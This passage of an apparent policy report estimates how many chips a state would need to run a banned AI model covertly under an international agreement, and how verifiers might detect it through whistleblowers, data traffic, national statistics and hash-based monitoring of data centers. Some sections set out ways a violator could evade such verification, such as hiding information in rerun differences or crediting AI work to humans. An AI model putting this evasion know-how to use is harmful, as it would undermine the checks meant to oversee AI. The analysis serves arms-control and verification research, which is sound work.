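As the AI's work accounts for a smaller share of output, the fleet needed grows slowly at first, then very steeply once the share falls below 2%. If a model could only write software, a state would have to double the country's supply of software to gain 1% in output. Few companies could use that much more software without also hiring salespeople, managers and people to install it.

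Checking the digital workers' output has a smaller effect. If each one takes up an hour of a person's day, the country loses an eighth of a worker for each one it gains, and it would need about 210,000 chips instead of 180,000. The loss is bigger if extra work never reaches the final product, as seems to have happened in many software teams. If only a third of it did, the state would need about 550,000 chips. This last figure is this report's own calculation, and the one-third share is an assumption.

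Judging by market prices, even this may be too optimistic. At about $18,000 each, Singapore's 4,600 chips would cost roughly $80 million and add $6 billion a year to output, so they would pay for themselves in five days (own arithmetic). By contrast, OpenAI's chips earned about $11,500 each in a year. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) calculate that a 100-megawatt data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, brings in almost $200 million a month. At that rate, adding $300 billion a year to American output would take about 125 such data centers, or 11 million to 16 million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic).

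Rental prices understate the gain to the economy, so the fleet needed is probably well below 11 million. But the figure of 180,000 is only valid if AI can replace average workers. In tests that Epoch AI's *Publications* summarized in November 2026, six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

### Why a fixed fleet does not speed up growth

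A fixed fleet raises output only once, so 180,000 hidden chips would speed up American growth only until they were all in use. To keep growth one percentage point higher every year, the state would need to add between 180,000 and 210,000 chips a year, reaching about 1.9 million by the tenth year (own arithmetic).

Adding chips to a hidden fleet is much harder than hiding a stock of old ones, because every new chip has to get past whatever controls the agreement puts on factories. If China diverted 80,000 H100-equivalents a year from Huawei's production, as in the earlier example, the diverted chips would raise China's growth by about 0.1 percentage points at the central rate (own arithmetic).

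A fixed fleet also ages. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. The usual reason is that newer ones are more profitable, not that the old ones have stopped working, so a covert fleet could last longer than that. If 5% of its chips failed each year and the state could not replace them, about 60% would be left after ten years (own arithmetic, with an assumed failure rate).

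Better software could nearly close the gap between the fleet that could be hidden and the fleet needed. If the state kept the same 180,000 chips but the work they did tripled each year, they would support 8 million digital workers after one year and 24 million after two, nearly the number that ten years of faster growth requires (own arithmetic). The value of a fixed fleet therefore depends above all on how quickly the number of workers per chip rises.

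### When 100,000 chips would be enough

For 100,000 chips to do 30% of American cognitive labor, each would have to do the work of 240 people, which is 16 times the central rate. The number of years needed to reach that rate is the logarithm of 16 divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency. That is 2.5 years if efficiency triples each year and 1.2 years if it rises tenfold each year. The table shows the same calculation for the other fleets (own arithmetic).

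| Covert fleet | Workers per chip needed | Multiple of the central rate | Years at 3-fold gains | Years at 10-fold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,400 | 160 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 240 | 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 500,000 | 48 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 24 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Uncertainty about the starting number of workers per chip matters almost as much as the rate of improvement. Starting from the low rate of 0.83, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need 5.2 years at threefold gains and 2.5 years at tenfold gains (own arithmetic).

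The central rate dates from October 2025. If efficiency rises tenfold a year from then, 100,000 chips would be enough by about the end of 2026, or by the spring of 2028 if it rises threefold a year (own arithmetic). These dates apply only to work that GPT-5 could already do. Reaching 30% automation requires a more capable model, which would probably start with fewer workers per chip.

Companies have so far used much of the gain in efficiency to attempt harder work. In 2026, OpenAI's researchers seemed to be getting only about one agent-workday from each chip per day, even though simpler tasks had become much cheaper. But harder work does not necessarily cost more. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months, even when it counted only models that met strict cost limits relative to a human. It warns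 that AI may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make the trend look better than it is.

### How fast the cost of inference is falling

Researchers agree that a given level of AI performance has become much cheaper, but their estimates of how fast differ widely. Epoch AI found that the cost of fixed levels of performance on five benchmarks, covering math, science and games of skill, had fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running language models, puts the factor at 5 to 10 a year.

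Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds fixed. *The Price of Progress* cites another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500, a set of math problems, but only 3.23 a year on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. A small model can do an easy task soon after a large one first can, but a hard task may require the large model for longer. Ordinary office work includes both easy and hard tasks, so no single benchmark gives the right rate of cost decline for a covert workforce.

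*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tries to measure the price of a completed task instead of the price of a token. It multiplies each model's posted price by the number of tokens the model uses on a fixed set of tests, then adjusts for quality. The combined index rises by 0.31 a year from April 2025, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. This does not show that tasks have stopped getting cheaper, partly because the study applies token counts from July and August 2026 to every earlier month, so it would miss a model that came to need fewer tokens over time. The paper concludes that its figures cannot test the steep declines found elsewhere.

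More importantly for a covert fleet, all of these studies measure what customers pay, and a lower price helps a violator only if the same work needs fewer chips. Suppose the price of a task falls from $10 to $1 in a year. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, so part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't help a state whose chips are already in place. Excluding that part leaves a 6.7-fold fall. If the AI company also cut its gross margin from 70% to 40%, that alone would halve the price, leaving a real efficiency gain of only about 3.4-fold (own arithmetic).

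New hardware also makes inference more efficient in ways that are not measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Improvements in memory and in the links between chips therefore allowed about 1.8 times as much agent work per H100-equivalent. A state that had to keep its old chips would get none of that improvement.

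If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, as the published estimates suggest, the implied yearly gains are roughly 3.4 to 8.7 times after correcting for cheaper chips, and 1.9 to 4.9 times after also correcting for better hardware. With both corrections, 100,000 old chips would reach the break-even point in about 1.7 to 4.3 years, or later if part of the price decline came from lower margins (own arithmetic). Threefold gains are therefore a better assumption than tenfold gains for a fleet that cannot replace its chips.

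Forecasts depend heavily on how fast inference costs fall. Milkweed projects enough computing to automate about 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027 if these costs keep falling at least tenfold a year. If they fall only threefold a year, the same calculation gives 9% in 2027 (own arithmetic).

An agreement could slow these gains. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better algorithms, so a violator would have fewer published ideas to copy and would have to do more of the research in secret. Chips it used for that research could not do economic work at the same time. If open research continued, the violator could copy better methods as others published them.

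Verifiers would then need to find smaller and smaller fleets. With threefold gains each year, 11,000 chips would do as much work after two years as 100,000 do today (own arithmetic). A limit on hidden chips that is safe when an agreement begins could be much too loose before the end of the decade.

### What rivals are allowed to run

A covert fleet gives a state a lead only if its rivals cannot get the same work from legal chips, and rivals differ greatly in how much legal computing they have. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, and the European Union less than 5%. If those shares apply to the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, the United States hosted about 15 million and the EU less than 1 million. A covert fleet of 500,000 would equal about 3% of the American total but more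 than half of the European one (own arithmetic).

A state that hides its chips also gives up what it could earn by using them openly. At the Carnegie paper's prices, 100,000 H100-equivalents would bring in roughly $2.4 billion a year (own arithmetic). If the agreement lets states run permitted models, a covert model is worth running only if its work is worth more than this lost income plus the cost of secrecy. That is likely only if the covert model is much better than the permitted ones.

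A country with a much better covert model could still use legal chips for the easy work. Suppose permitted AI could do 20% of American cognitive labor and the covert model could do 30%. The covert fleet would then have to supply only the last 10%, or 8 million digital workers. At the central rate, that would take about 530,000 chips instead of 1.6 million. But the last 10% would be the hardest work, and if each chip could run only one or two workers, the fleet would need between 4 million and 8 million chips (own arithmetic). Dividing the work this way would help the violator only if the better model was also efficient.

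The advantage becomes small when legal chips are plentiful, as in Plan A, which has 500,000 covert chips and some 200 million legal ones. Suppose China legally has 20 million chips, uses half for economic work and gets 15 digital workers from each. The covert fleet would add 7.5 million digital workers to the 150 million China already had. With an elasticity of one-half, Chinese output would rise by about 0.24%, compared with 0.6% with no permitted AI, because the legal chips would already have done much of the work that the covert ones could do (own arithmetic, with assumed figures for China).

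The AI Futures Project's argument is about research more than ordinary labor. In the online discussion of its *AI 2040*, which contains Plan A, team members argue that computing is a key driver of AI progress and that a covert project would have far too little of it. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million legal chips, or 200 times as many as in the covert fleet (own arithmetic), do AI research. Plan A is also meant to make progress depend on more computing instead of new algorithms, so that the covert project has less to copy.

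Comparing the number of chips probably exaggerates the difference in research speed. In a July 2026 report, Epoch AI argues that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by how well they can divide up their work and combine the results. If we assume that research speed rises only with the square root of the number of chips, a project with 200 times as many chips as the covert one would move about 14 times as fast (own arithmetic), which would still leave the covert project at a large disadvantage.

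Some readers of *AI 2040* see a more serious weakness. They expect researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a very powerful model on modest hardware. Under the research transparency that Plan A requires, a covert project could read about the discovery and use it immediately. Another reader replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, a project with a small fleet could read every paper and still be unable to use most of the improvements.

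The authors are less confident about a world that has destroyed its chip industry. One of them says that a covert project with about 100,000 chips would give little advantage in Plan A, but might matter if other countries had dismantled the supply chain. In this author's example, the project has improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 between 2030 and 2040 and is a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over how to restart AI development drag on. The author says it is not obvious how this would turn out.

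The economic argument holds only if the software improves. Without improvement, 100,000 chips would raise Chinese output by about 0.1%, however few chips other countries had. With a tenfold improvement, the gain would be 1.2%. With a hundredfold improvement, the fleet would do the work of 150 million people and add 8% to 12% to output, depending on how severe the bottlenecks were (own arithmetic). A hundredfold improvement over ten years requires a factor of about 1.6 a year, which is well below recent rates, but a small secret team would lack the industry that produced them.

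Dismantling the chip industry would also make the covert fleet harder to maintain and its work harder to use. In the author's scenario, people live without computers by 2040, and digital workers would be little use to companies without digital records. But the advantage would last longer. In Plan A, rivals that discovered a better covert model could run a similar one on millions of existing chips as soon as they had trained or obtained it. Without a chip industry, they would have to rebuild the factories first, and then the data centers. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build even today, when companies can buy the chips.

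## Whether the work itself could be kept secret

A state that had hidden about 180,000 chips, enough by the central estimate to raise American output by 1%, would still have to get the AI's work to people who could use it. Inspectors who never found the chips might then learn of the work from the people who handled it, from data traffic, from companies that produced more than their staff could have produced alone, or from national statistics. Some of these signs are much stronger than others.

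### How many people would handle the work

A 1% rise in American output would take 2.7 million digital workers. If each one's work needed an hour of checking a day, the checking would occupy about 340,000 people full-time. The same percentage gain would take 1.5 million full-time checkers in China and 8,600 in Singapore (own arithmetic). If ordinary employees did the checking alongside their other duties, more people would see the work.

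Most of the people doing the work would know that they were using AI but not that an agreement had banned it. They could still reveal the secret model by accident, for example by describing to a colleague abroad a task that no permitted model can do. Officials who knew about the ban could reveal the model on purpose.

Three of the six verification methods that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, so states could set them up before any monitoring hardware was ready. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these programs would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Using the model for economic gain would involve many accomplices, and many of the users would have no special loyalty to the project.

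*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an opinion post about AI companies, argues that a few scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, in which case far fewer people would know what was going on than in past projects of that size. It also suggests that the public might dismiss a whistleblower's claims as hype, although a commenter replies that internal documents or samples of the model's work could be convincing.

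This argument applies better to building a model than to using one across an economy. AI can replace many of the people who develop and run the model, but customers, managers and officials still have to receive what it produces. If the agreement let inspectors follow up a credible report, a whistleblower would not have to convince the public.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The best historical evidence against relying on whistleblowers is the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. At about the same time, its leaders began a new program to genetically engineer more effective bacteria and viruses, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

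The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that, at its peak, the program employed 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, plus about 10,000 in Defense Ministry laboratories. It also cites other estimates of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, most of the staff did not have doctorates, but technicians also learned sensitive details about dangerous strains and weapon designs.

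Foreign governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people in 1979. They got a detailed account only in 1989, about 17 years into the new program, when the director of one of the main institutes became the first major defector. The United States and Britain protested privately in 1990, and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992.

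Secrecy inside the program was strict but imperfect. Zilinskas found that even managers in its civilian branch did not know about top-level decisions. Scientists there still learned some of the military's plans from army colleagues, partly through casual conversation. Nearly everything outsiders now know comes from former employees, because the official documents remain classified.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is an imperfect comparison for a covert AI model for two reasons. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so a defector's report could not lead to a compulsory search. The weapons also stayed in laboratories, test sites and military stores, whereas a model that raised national output would have users throughout the economy. The Soviet case is therefore better evidence about a model that a few ministries use than about one that serves thousands of companies.

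### Estimating the risk of exposure

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how the number of people who know a secret affects how long it lasts. In his model, each person has the same small chance of revealing it every year, whether deliberately or by accident, and a single leak is enough. If p is that chance, N the number of people and t the number of years, the chance of exposure is approximately

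1 − e^(−p × N × t)

Grimes estimated the leak rate, p, from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance program, misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest rate, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case the highest, about 245 in a million. At the lowest rate, around 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure.

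The table applies both rates to a covert model over five years (own arithmetic). It assumes that everyone counted knows the secret.

| People who know | Where the number comes from | Chance of exposure, lowest rate | Chance of exposure, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A small state project, for illustration | 1% | 46% |
| 8,600 | Checkers for a 1% gain in Singapore | 16% | Over 99% |
| 340,000 | Checkers for a 1% gain in the United States | Over 99% | Over 99% |

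The Soviet program stayed secret longer than the model predicts. With 40,000 people and the lowest leak rate, a secret has an even chance of coming out within about four years and only a 6% chance of lasting 17 (own calculation, assuming peak staff throughout). One explanation is that few of the staff knew enough to count as being in on the secret. At one virus institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 were cleared for the offensive work, though others could probably guess.

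Critics have found serious problems with Grimes's estimates. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes used only secrets that had come out, since nobody can count the ones that have not, which could make his leak rates too high. But Grimes also counted everyone in an organization as knowing its secret, which makes the rates too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the leak rate for that case would be a hundred times higher (own arithmetic). There is no way to tell which error is larger.

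Hagen also argues that a leak does not always expose a secret, because people may not believe the leak. He cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only for a time. If a covert model kept output in a $30 trillion economy 1% higher for five years before it was discovered, the country would gain about $1.5 trillion (own arithmetic).

The formula also gives wrong results when the number of people changes over time, as Robbins (2017) found in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, though he thought this hardly affected the conclusions. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used a version that adds up the risk as the number changes.

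The exact formula in the 2016 paper also has a problem with very large groups. It replaces p × N with a yearly risk that can never exceed 1, so even a secret shared by millions takes about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The 2021 paper measures risk by the week and gives 45 weeks for a secret shared by about 887,000 drug company employees, but measuring the same leak rate by the year would give about three years (own arithmetic). The simpler formula used for the table avoids this problem, but its percentages are only as reliable as the leak rates. They are most useful for showing how quickly the risk grows as more people learn the secret.

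### What data traffic could show

The volume of data entering and leaving a hidden site is a weak sign of AI work there, because text takes up very little space. At the rate Epoch AI's figures imply for OpenAI, 100,000 H100-equivalents would process about 4 trillion tokens a day. Chatbot services add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token they send, according to a proposal for monitoring data centers, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). If every token left the site in that form, the traffic would average 74 gigabits a second (own arithmetic). One 100-gigabit link, a typical connection at the edge of a data center, could carry that. The real figure would be much lower, since most of the tokens agents process are ones they read or use for reasoning.

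Verifiers could learn more from the pattern of connections. A site would be suspicious if it had no known business but exchanged data with thousands of companies during working hours. But many ordinary data centers also serve thousands of companies, so traffic is more useful for checking a site that verifiers already suspect than for finding a secret one.

### Output that nobody can explain

A company that did far more work than its employees could manage would attract attention from customers, competitors and tax inspectors. But if the gain were spread evenly, so that every company in the country produced 1% more, no single company would stand out. If the whole gain came from one industry, the earlier calculation of bottlenecks implies that an industry making up 5% of the economy would have to do about 25% more work, and one making up 2% would have to do twice as much work as before.

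Unusual output is easier to explain when some AI is permitted. In the earlier example of China, a covert fleet added 7.5 million digital workers to the 150 million on legal chips, an increase of 5%. Verifiers could not detect that increase by comparing total output with the number of legal chips, because the number of workers per chip is too uncertain. If the agreement banned nearly all advanced AI, the output of the same 7.5 million workers would be much harder to explain.

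The quality of a covert model's work can be stronger evidence that the model exists than the quantity. If the model could do tasks that every permitted model failed at, a few examples of its work might be enough to raise suspicion. But skilled people could have produced some of those examples, and verifiers would need to know what the best permitted models could do at the time.

### A 1% gain in the national accounts

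National statistics are the weakest of these signs when the gain is 1%. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimates each quarter's growth about a month after the quarter ends and later revises that estimate. The average revision from the first estimate to the latest is about 1.2 percentage points at an annual rate, ignoring direction.

If a covert model raised American output by 1% over one year, annualized growth would be about one percentage point higher in each quarter. That is less than the average revision to a single quarter's growth figure. Averaging the four quarters would reduce the average revision to about 0.6 points if their errors were unrelated. Even then, errors alone would make growth look at least one point too high in about one year out of eleven (own arithmetic, assuming normally distributed errors).

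Even with perfect economic figures, verifiers could not tell whether a secret model had raised growth unless they knew how fast the economy would have grown without it. Interest rates, energy prices, harvests and permitted AI can all change growth by as much as the model would.

China's figures are even harder to use. After an economic census, its National Bureau of Statistics raised its estimate of 2023 output by 2.7%, almost three times the gain in question. It had raised the 2018 figure by 2.1% after the previous census. The suspected state would also be publishing the statistics itself, although other countries could compare its export figures with their own import records.

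Larger gains would be easier to see. If growth were one percentage point faster every year, output would be about 5% higher after five years (own arithmetic). Automating 30% of American cognitive labor could add 7–8% to output. Revisions to the statistics could not easily account for either gain, but the statistics would not show whether the cause was a forbidden model, a permitted one or something else. Trade and patent figures would not show the cause either. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and the number of applications can rise just because a government pays companies to file more.

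### If the model ran in a declared data center

A state might run the forbidden model on chips that inspectors had already counted, so verifiers would need to know what those chips were doing. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a device on every data connection between a data center and the outside world. The device would turn the data passing through it into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. Verifiers would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data, so business secrets would stay private.

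Later, the verifiers would choose some records at random. The operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the declared model on the same inputs. If the operator had changed the data, the hashes would no longer match. If another model had done the work, the declared model would normally give a different answer.

Random checks are very good at detecting violations large enough to affect an economy. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if one record in a thousand was false. In the example with 7.5 million covert digital workers, about 5% of the country's AI work would be forbidden. That work would not be visible in national statistics, but if all of it ran in monitored data centers, about 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding some of it (own arithmetic).

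Nobody has yet tested the full system. Running the same model twice does not always give the same result, so verifiers need a reliable way to tell harmless differences from false records. Someone could also hide some information in these differences. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure that data had no other way out of the building. The system would not find undeclared data centers.

Monitoring the data that leaves a building is of limited use against secret research, which might have value while it stays inside. Economic work is different because it has to reach a customer or an office somewhere.

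False alarms are another difficulty. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on a similar system, expects verifiers to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If hardware or software faults affected one honest record in 100,000, a million checks a day would produce ten false alarms (own arithmetic, with an assumed fault rate). The draft therefore calls for testing to learn what ordinary faults look like, and for an agreed procedure to investigate alarms those faults don't explain. Without that procedure, a violator could blame a fault, or an honest state could be accused because of a broken chip.

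The draft also explains why monitoring does not have to be perfect. A state cheating secretly has to avoid detection every time, so it should be deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the cost of being caught, is greater than the gain. For a gain of $300 billion, that cost would have to exceed $3 trillion if the chance of detection were 10%, but only about $330 billion if it were 90% (own arithmetic).

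### How the signs depend on who uses the model

If the state offered the model openly to companies, the model's abilities would be the strongest sign that it was secretly running one. Foreign researchers could read advertisements and contracts, talk to customers and perhaps try the model themselves. If each company used an average of 100 digital workers, a 1% gain in American output would involve about 27,000 companies (own arithmetic, assumed average). The state could claim that the service used a permitted model, but verifiers could ask the state to produce the same results with that model. The service would probably attract suspicion within months, unless permitted models were almost as good.

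If the model were used only inside a few state bodies, it would have no customers, and its effect would be too small to see in national statistics. The main risk of exposure would come from staff, defectors and foreign intelligence, as it did in the Soviet case. But the economic gain would be much smaller. If 10,000 officials each directed 30 digital workers, together these 300,000 would raise American output by about 0.1% and Chinese output by less than 0.03% (own arithmetic). To raise American output by 1%, each official would have to direct 270, which is possible only if the work needs very little checking.

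The hardest case for verifiers is a model whose work the state credits to people or to permitted AI. Customers might see nothing unusual, so verifiers would have to compare the work with its supposed source. If a permitted model did the work in a monitored data center, the data center's records should show it. If people did it, the company should have had enough qualified staff and working hours. A mismatch in either case could be strong evidence against a particular company, but only if the agreement gave verifiers access to the company's records. Without that access, they would depend mainly on employees, who would know that they had not done the work.

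## Economic gains that need fewer running copies

A state could run a few copies of a covert model on problems whose solutions everyone can use, instead of spreading the model's labor over the whole economy. For example, once someone invents a cheaper way to make steel, every steelworks in the country can use it for decades. If a few thousand copies could produce enough inventions like this, a large economic gain would not require a large number of copies, and the first premise of the argument would fail.

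Suppose 1,000 digital engineers found a way to make electricity 10% cheaper in a country where electricity accounts for 2% of output. By Hulten's rule, the country would gain 0.2% of output, or $60 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. The engineers would need 67 chips at the central rate of 15 workers per chip. In ordinary American jobs, the same 1,000 digital workers would add about $110 million a year (own arithmetic, with assumed savings). But no one can guarantee a discovery, so a fair comparison has to use the average gain from research.

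### The same workers in research

At the central rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents support 1.5 million digital workers. In ordinary jobs, they would raise American output by about 0.5%. As researchers, they would be a much larger addition to the existing workforce. The United States has about 1.6 million full-time researchers and China about 2.5 million (both rounded from official counts of the early 2020s, so today's numbers are probably higher). The digital workers would add less than 1% to the American workforce but 94% to the number of American researchers. In China, they would add 0.2% to the workforce and 60% to the number of researchers (own arithmetic).

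Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain, grew by about 0.8% a year in the United States from 1988 to 2022. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about half of that growth, 0.4% a year, to private and public research and development (R&D). If twice as many researchers made twice as much progress, the 1.5 million would add a little under 0.4% to output in the first year and as much again in the second. By then they would have added more than they could in ordinary jobs (own arithmetic).

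Epoch AI argues that ordinary work, not research, will be the main source of AI's economic value, because it estimates that a 1% increase in labor raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D. But it also says the United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor for R&D. Together, these ratios imply that a given amount of labor is about four times as valuable in research as elsewhere (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's argument is about AI that is plentiful enough to work throughout the economy. A violator with few chips cares more about how much each AI worker adds, which is more in research by these figures.

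*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Epoch AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to favor research. It argues that a somewhat more able researcher can be vastly more productive, and that science depends more on its best ideas than on avoiding bad ones. A model that is often wrong but occasionally brilliant could therefore be more useful in research than in accounting, though someone would still have to find out which of its ideas are good.

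### Ideas get harder to find

Doubling the number of researchers does not double progress forever. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Epoch AI calculates from estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that output rises by about 0.3% for each 1% increase in R&D spending. A simple formula shows how this slows a country that does extra research:

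yearly growth from research = g × m ÷ (1 + lead)^(1/e)

Here g is the growth that research would have produced anyway, and m is the research workforce as a multiple of its former size. The lead is how far productivity is above the level it would otherwise have reached, and e is the percentage rise in output from 1% more research. If e is 0.3, a country that is 10% ahead needs 1.37 times as much research for each further gain as it would with no lead. If e is 0.12, a fifth of Epoch AI's figure for labor, it needs 2.2 times as much (own arithmetic).

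The choice of e depends partly on what causes growth, which is disputed. Epoch AI objects that the figure of 0.3 assumes without support that R&D explains all growth in total factor productivity. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge also raise productivity. The table therefore includes an optimistic case, with e at 0.3 and g at 0.8%, and a cautious one, with e at 0.12 and g at 0.4%. It assumes that digital researchers are as good as human ones and that companies use their results immediately (own arithmetic).

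| Use of 1.5 million digital workers in the United States | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Research, cautious case | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 8% |
| Research, optimistic case | 0.7% | 3.4% | 6.1% | 22% |

The advantage of research over ordinary work would be even larger in China. In ordinary jobs, the 1.5 million AI workers would raise Chinese output by only about 0.1%, because they would be a tiny share of the workforce. An invention, however, can serve a large workforce as easily as a small one. If the American values of e and g held in China, the same workers would add 1.9% to 4.0% over ten years as researchers (own arithmetic).

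Growing one percentage point a year faster would be harder. In the United States, it would take 2 million digital researchers in the first year in the optimistic case and 4 million in the cautious one, which would need 130,000 to 270,000 chips at the central rate. The state would then have to add more each year as ideas became harder to find (own arithmetic).

These results depend heavily on how many digital researchers each chip can run. At one per chip, roughly the rate at OpenAI in 2026, 100,000 chips would enlarge the American research workforce by only 6% and raise output by 0.2% to 0.4% after ten years (own arithmetic). Research would still be a better use of the chips than ordinary work, but the gain would fall well short of the 1% test.

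### Experiments, factories and approvals

Much of a researcher's job takes more than abstract reasoning. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

If the 1.5 million digital workers could do only those six of the 14 tasks, and each task took equal time, they would more than triple the amount of reasoning work in American research. But total research effort would rise by only 42%, with the same elasticity of substitution of one-half as before. In the cautious case, the gain after ten years would fall from 2.9% to 1.3%. Even an unlimited number of digital workers could not raise research effort by more than 75% (own arithmetic).

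Six out of 14 is probably too low for current models. Epoch AI classified planning a study and running a long project as requiring more than reasoning, and agents have since improved at both. Medicine also involves more laboratory work than some other fields. But physical work remains a limit, because an agent that can plan an experiment still needs a person or a robot to carry it out.

Inference Magazine concludes that the number of experiments researchers can run will probably limit progress in chips, robotics and biomedicine. Each field also has delays after the experiments end. A model might propose a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors have to give it to patients and wait for results, which regulators have to review. A better chip design is worth little until a factory makes the chip. If the agreement put inspectors in chip factories, a violator would have to manufacture the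 design openly and pass it off as the work of its human engineers.

Some people in the industry expect AI to shorten these delays greatly. Inference Magazine quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as predicting that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. A model could save time by choosing better experiments, running simulations and ruling out drugs that are likely to fail. But Amodei's prediction is about powerful AI working openly with the world's laboratories, and a secret project would have access to far fewer of them.

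Software avoids many of these delays, because a company can start using a better program the day it is ready. AI research differs from other software work because its experiments need the same chips that digital researchers would run on. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the Gemini program would progress about five times faster with ten times as much computing. By that estimate, a project that gave up half of its experimental computing to run digital researchers would lose about 38% of its speed unless their ideas made up for it (own arithmetic). Inference Magazine concludes that running digital researchers makes sense only if their ideas are better than those of the best humans.

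The evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Agents had clearly become useful to researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but people still had to supervise them and often step in. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. If that work had taken no time and the rest had gone no faster, the whole would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (own arithmetic). AI research is also unusually easy to automate, because most of it happens on computers and an experiment can give a result within hours.

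### Financial trading

Trading requires no factory or laboratory, and a small team can handle enormous sums. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that an AI company could fund a secret project by using its secret model in quantitative finance, where mathematical models choose the trades. The post chooses this field because intellectual work there earns so much per person. A fund that managed $100 billion and earned an extra 20% a year would make an extra $20 billion annually, eleven times the cost of 100,000 H100-equivalents at the price used earlier (own arithmetic, with assumed returns).

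The same profit may be small for a national economy. Twenty billion dollars is about 0.07% of American output but more than 3% of Singapore's (own arithmetic). The state could not keep increasing the profit just by investing more, because buying a large amount of an underpriced asset pushes up its price and removes the opportunity. Mispriced assets are also limited, and other traders with permitted AI would be looking for the same ones.

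Most of a trader's extra profit is somebody else's loss. It raises national income only when the loser is foreign, and even then the country does not produce more. Trading can also make prices more accurate, which helps investors put money into better companies, but that benefit is usually much smaller than the trader's profit, and foreigners share it. Trading could make a small state noticeably richer or pay for a covert fleet, but it could hardly raise a large country's output by 1%.

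### What East Germany gained from stolen technology

East Germany is a rare test of whether secretly obtained knowledge can help a whole economy. Its security service, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in West German companies and universities, partly because Western embargoes kept East Germany from buying advanced technology. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated that without this spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

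The data come from a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It records 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information, with the date, source and keywords for each. In the 2017 working paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson matched the most common keywords to 16 industries. For each industry, they compared the amount of information that arrived over three years, relative to the industry's output, with the change in its productivity gap over the next three. They controlled for patent applications in both countries and for how far behind each industry had started.

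Industries that received more information caught up faster. In the working paper, an increase in information of one standard deviation (a typical difference between observations) narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points over three years. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), a summary by an American technology policy institute, gives 7.3 points for the published version.

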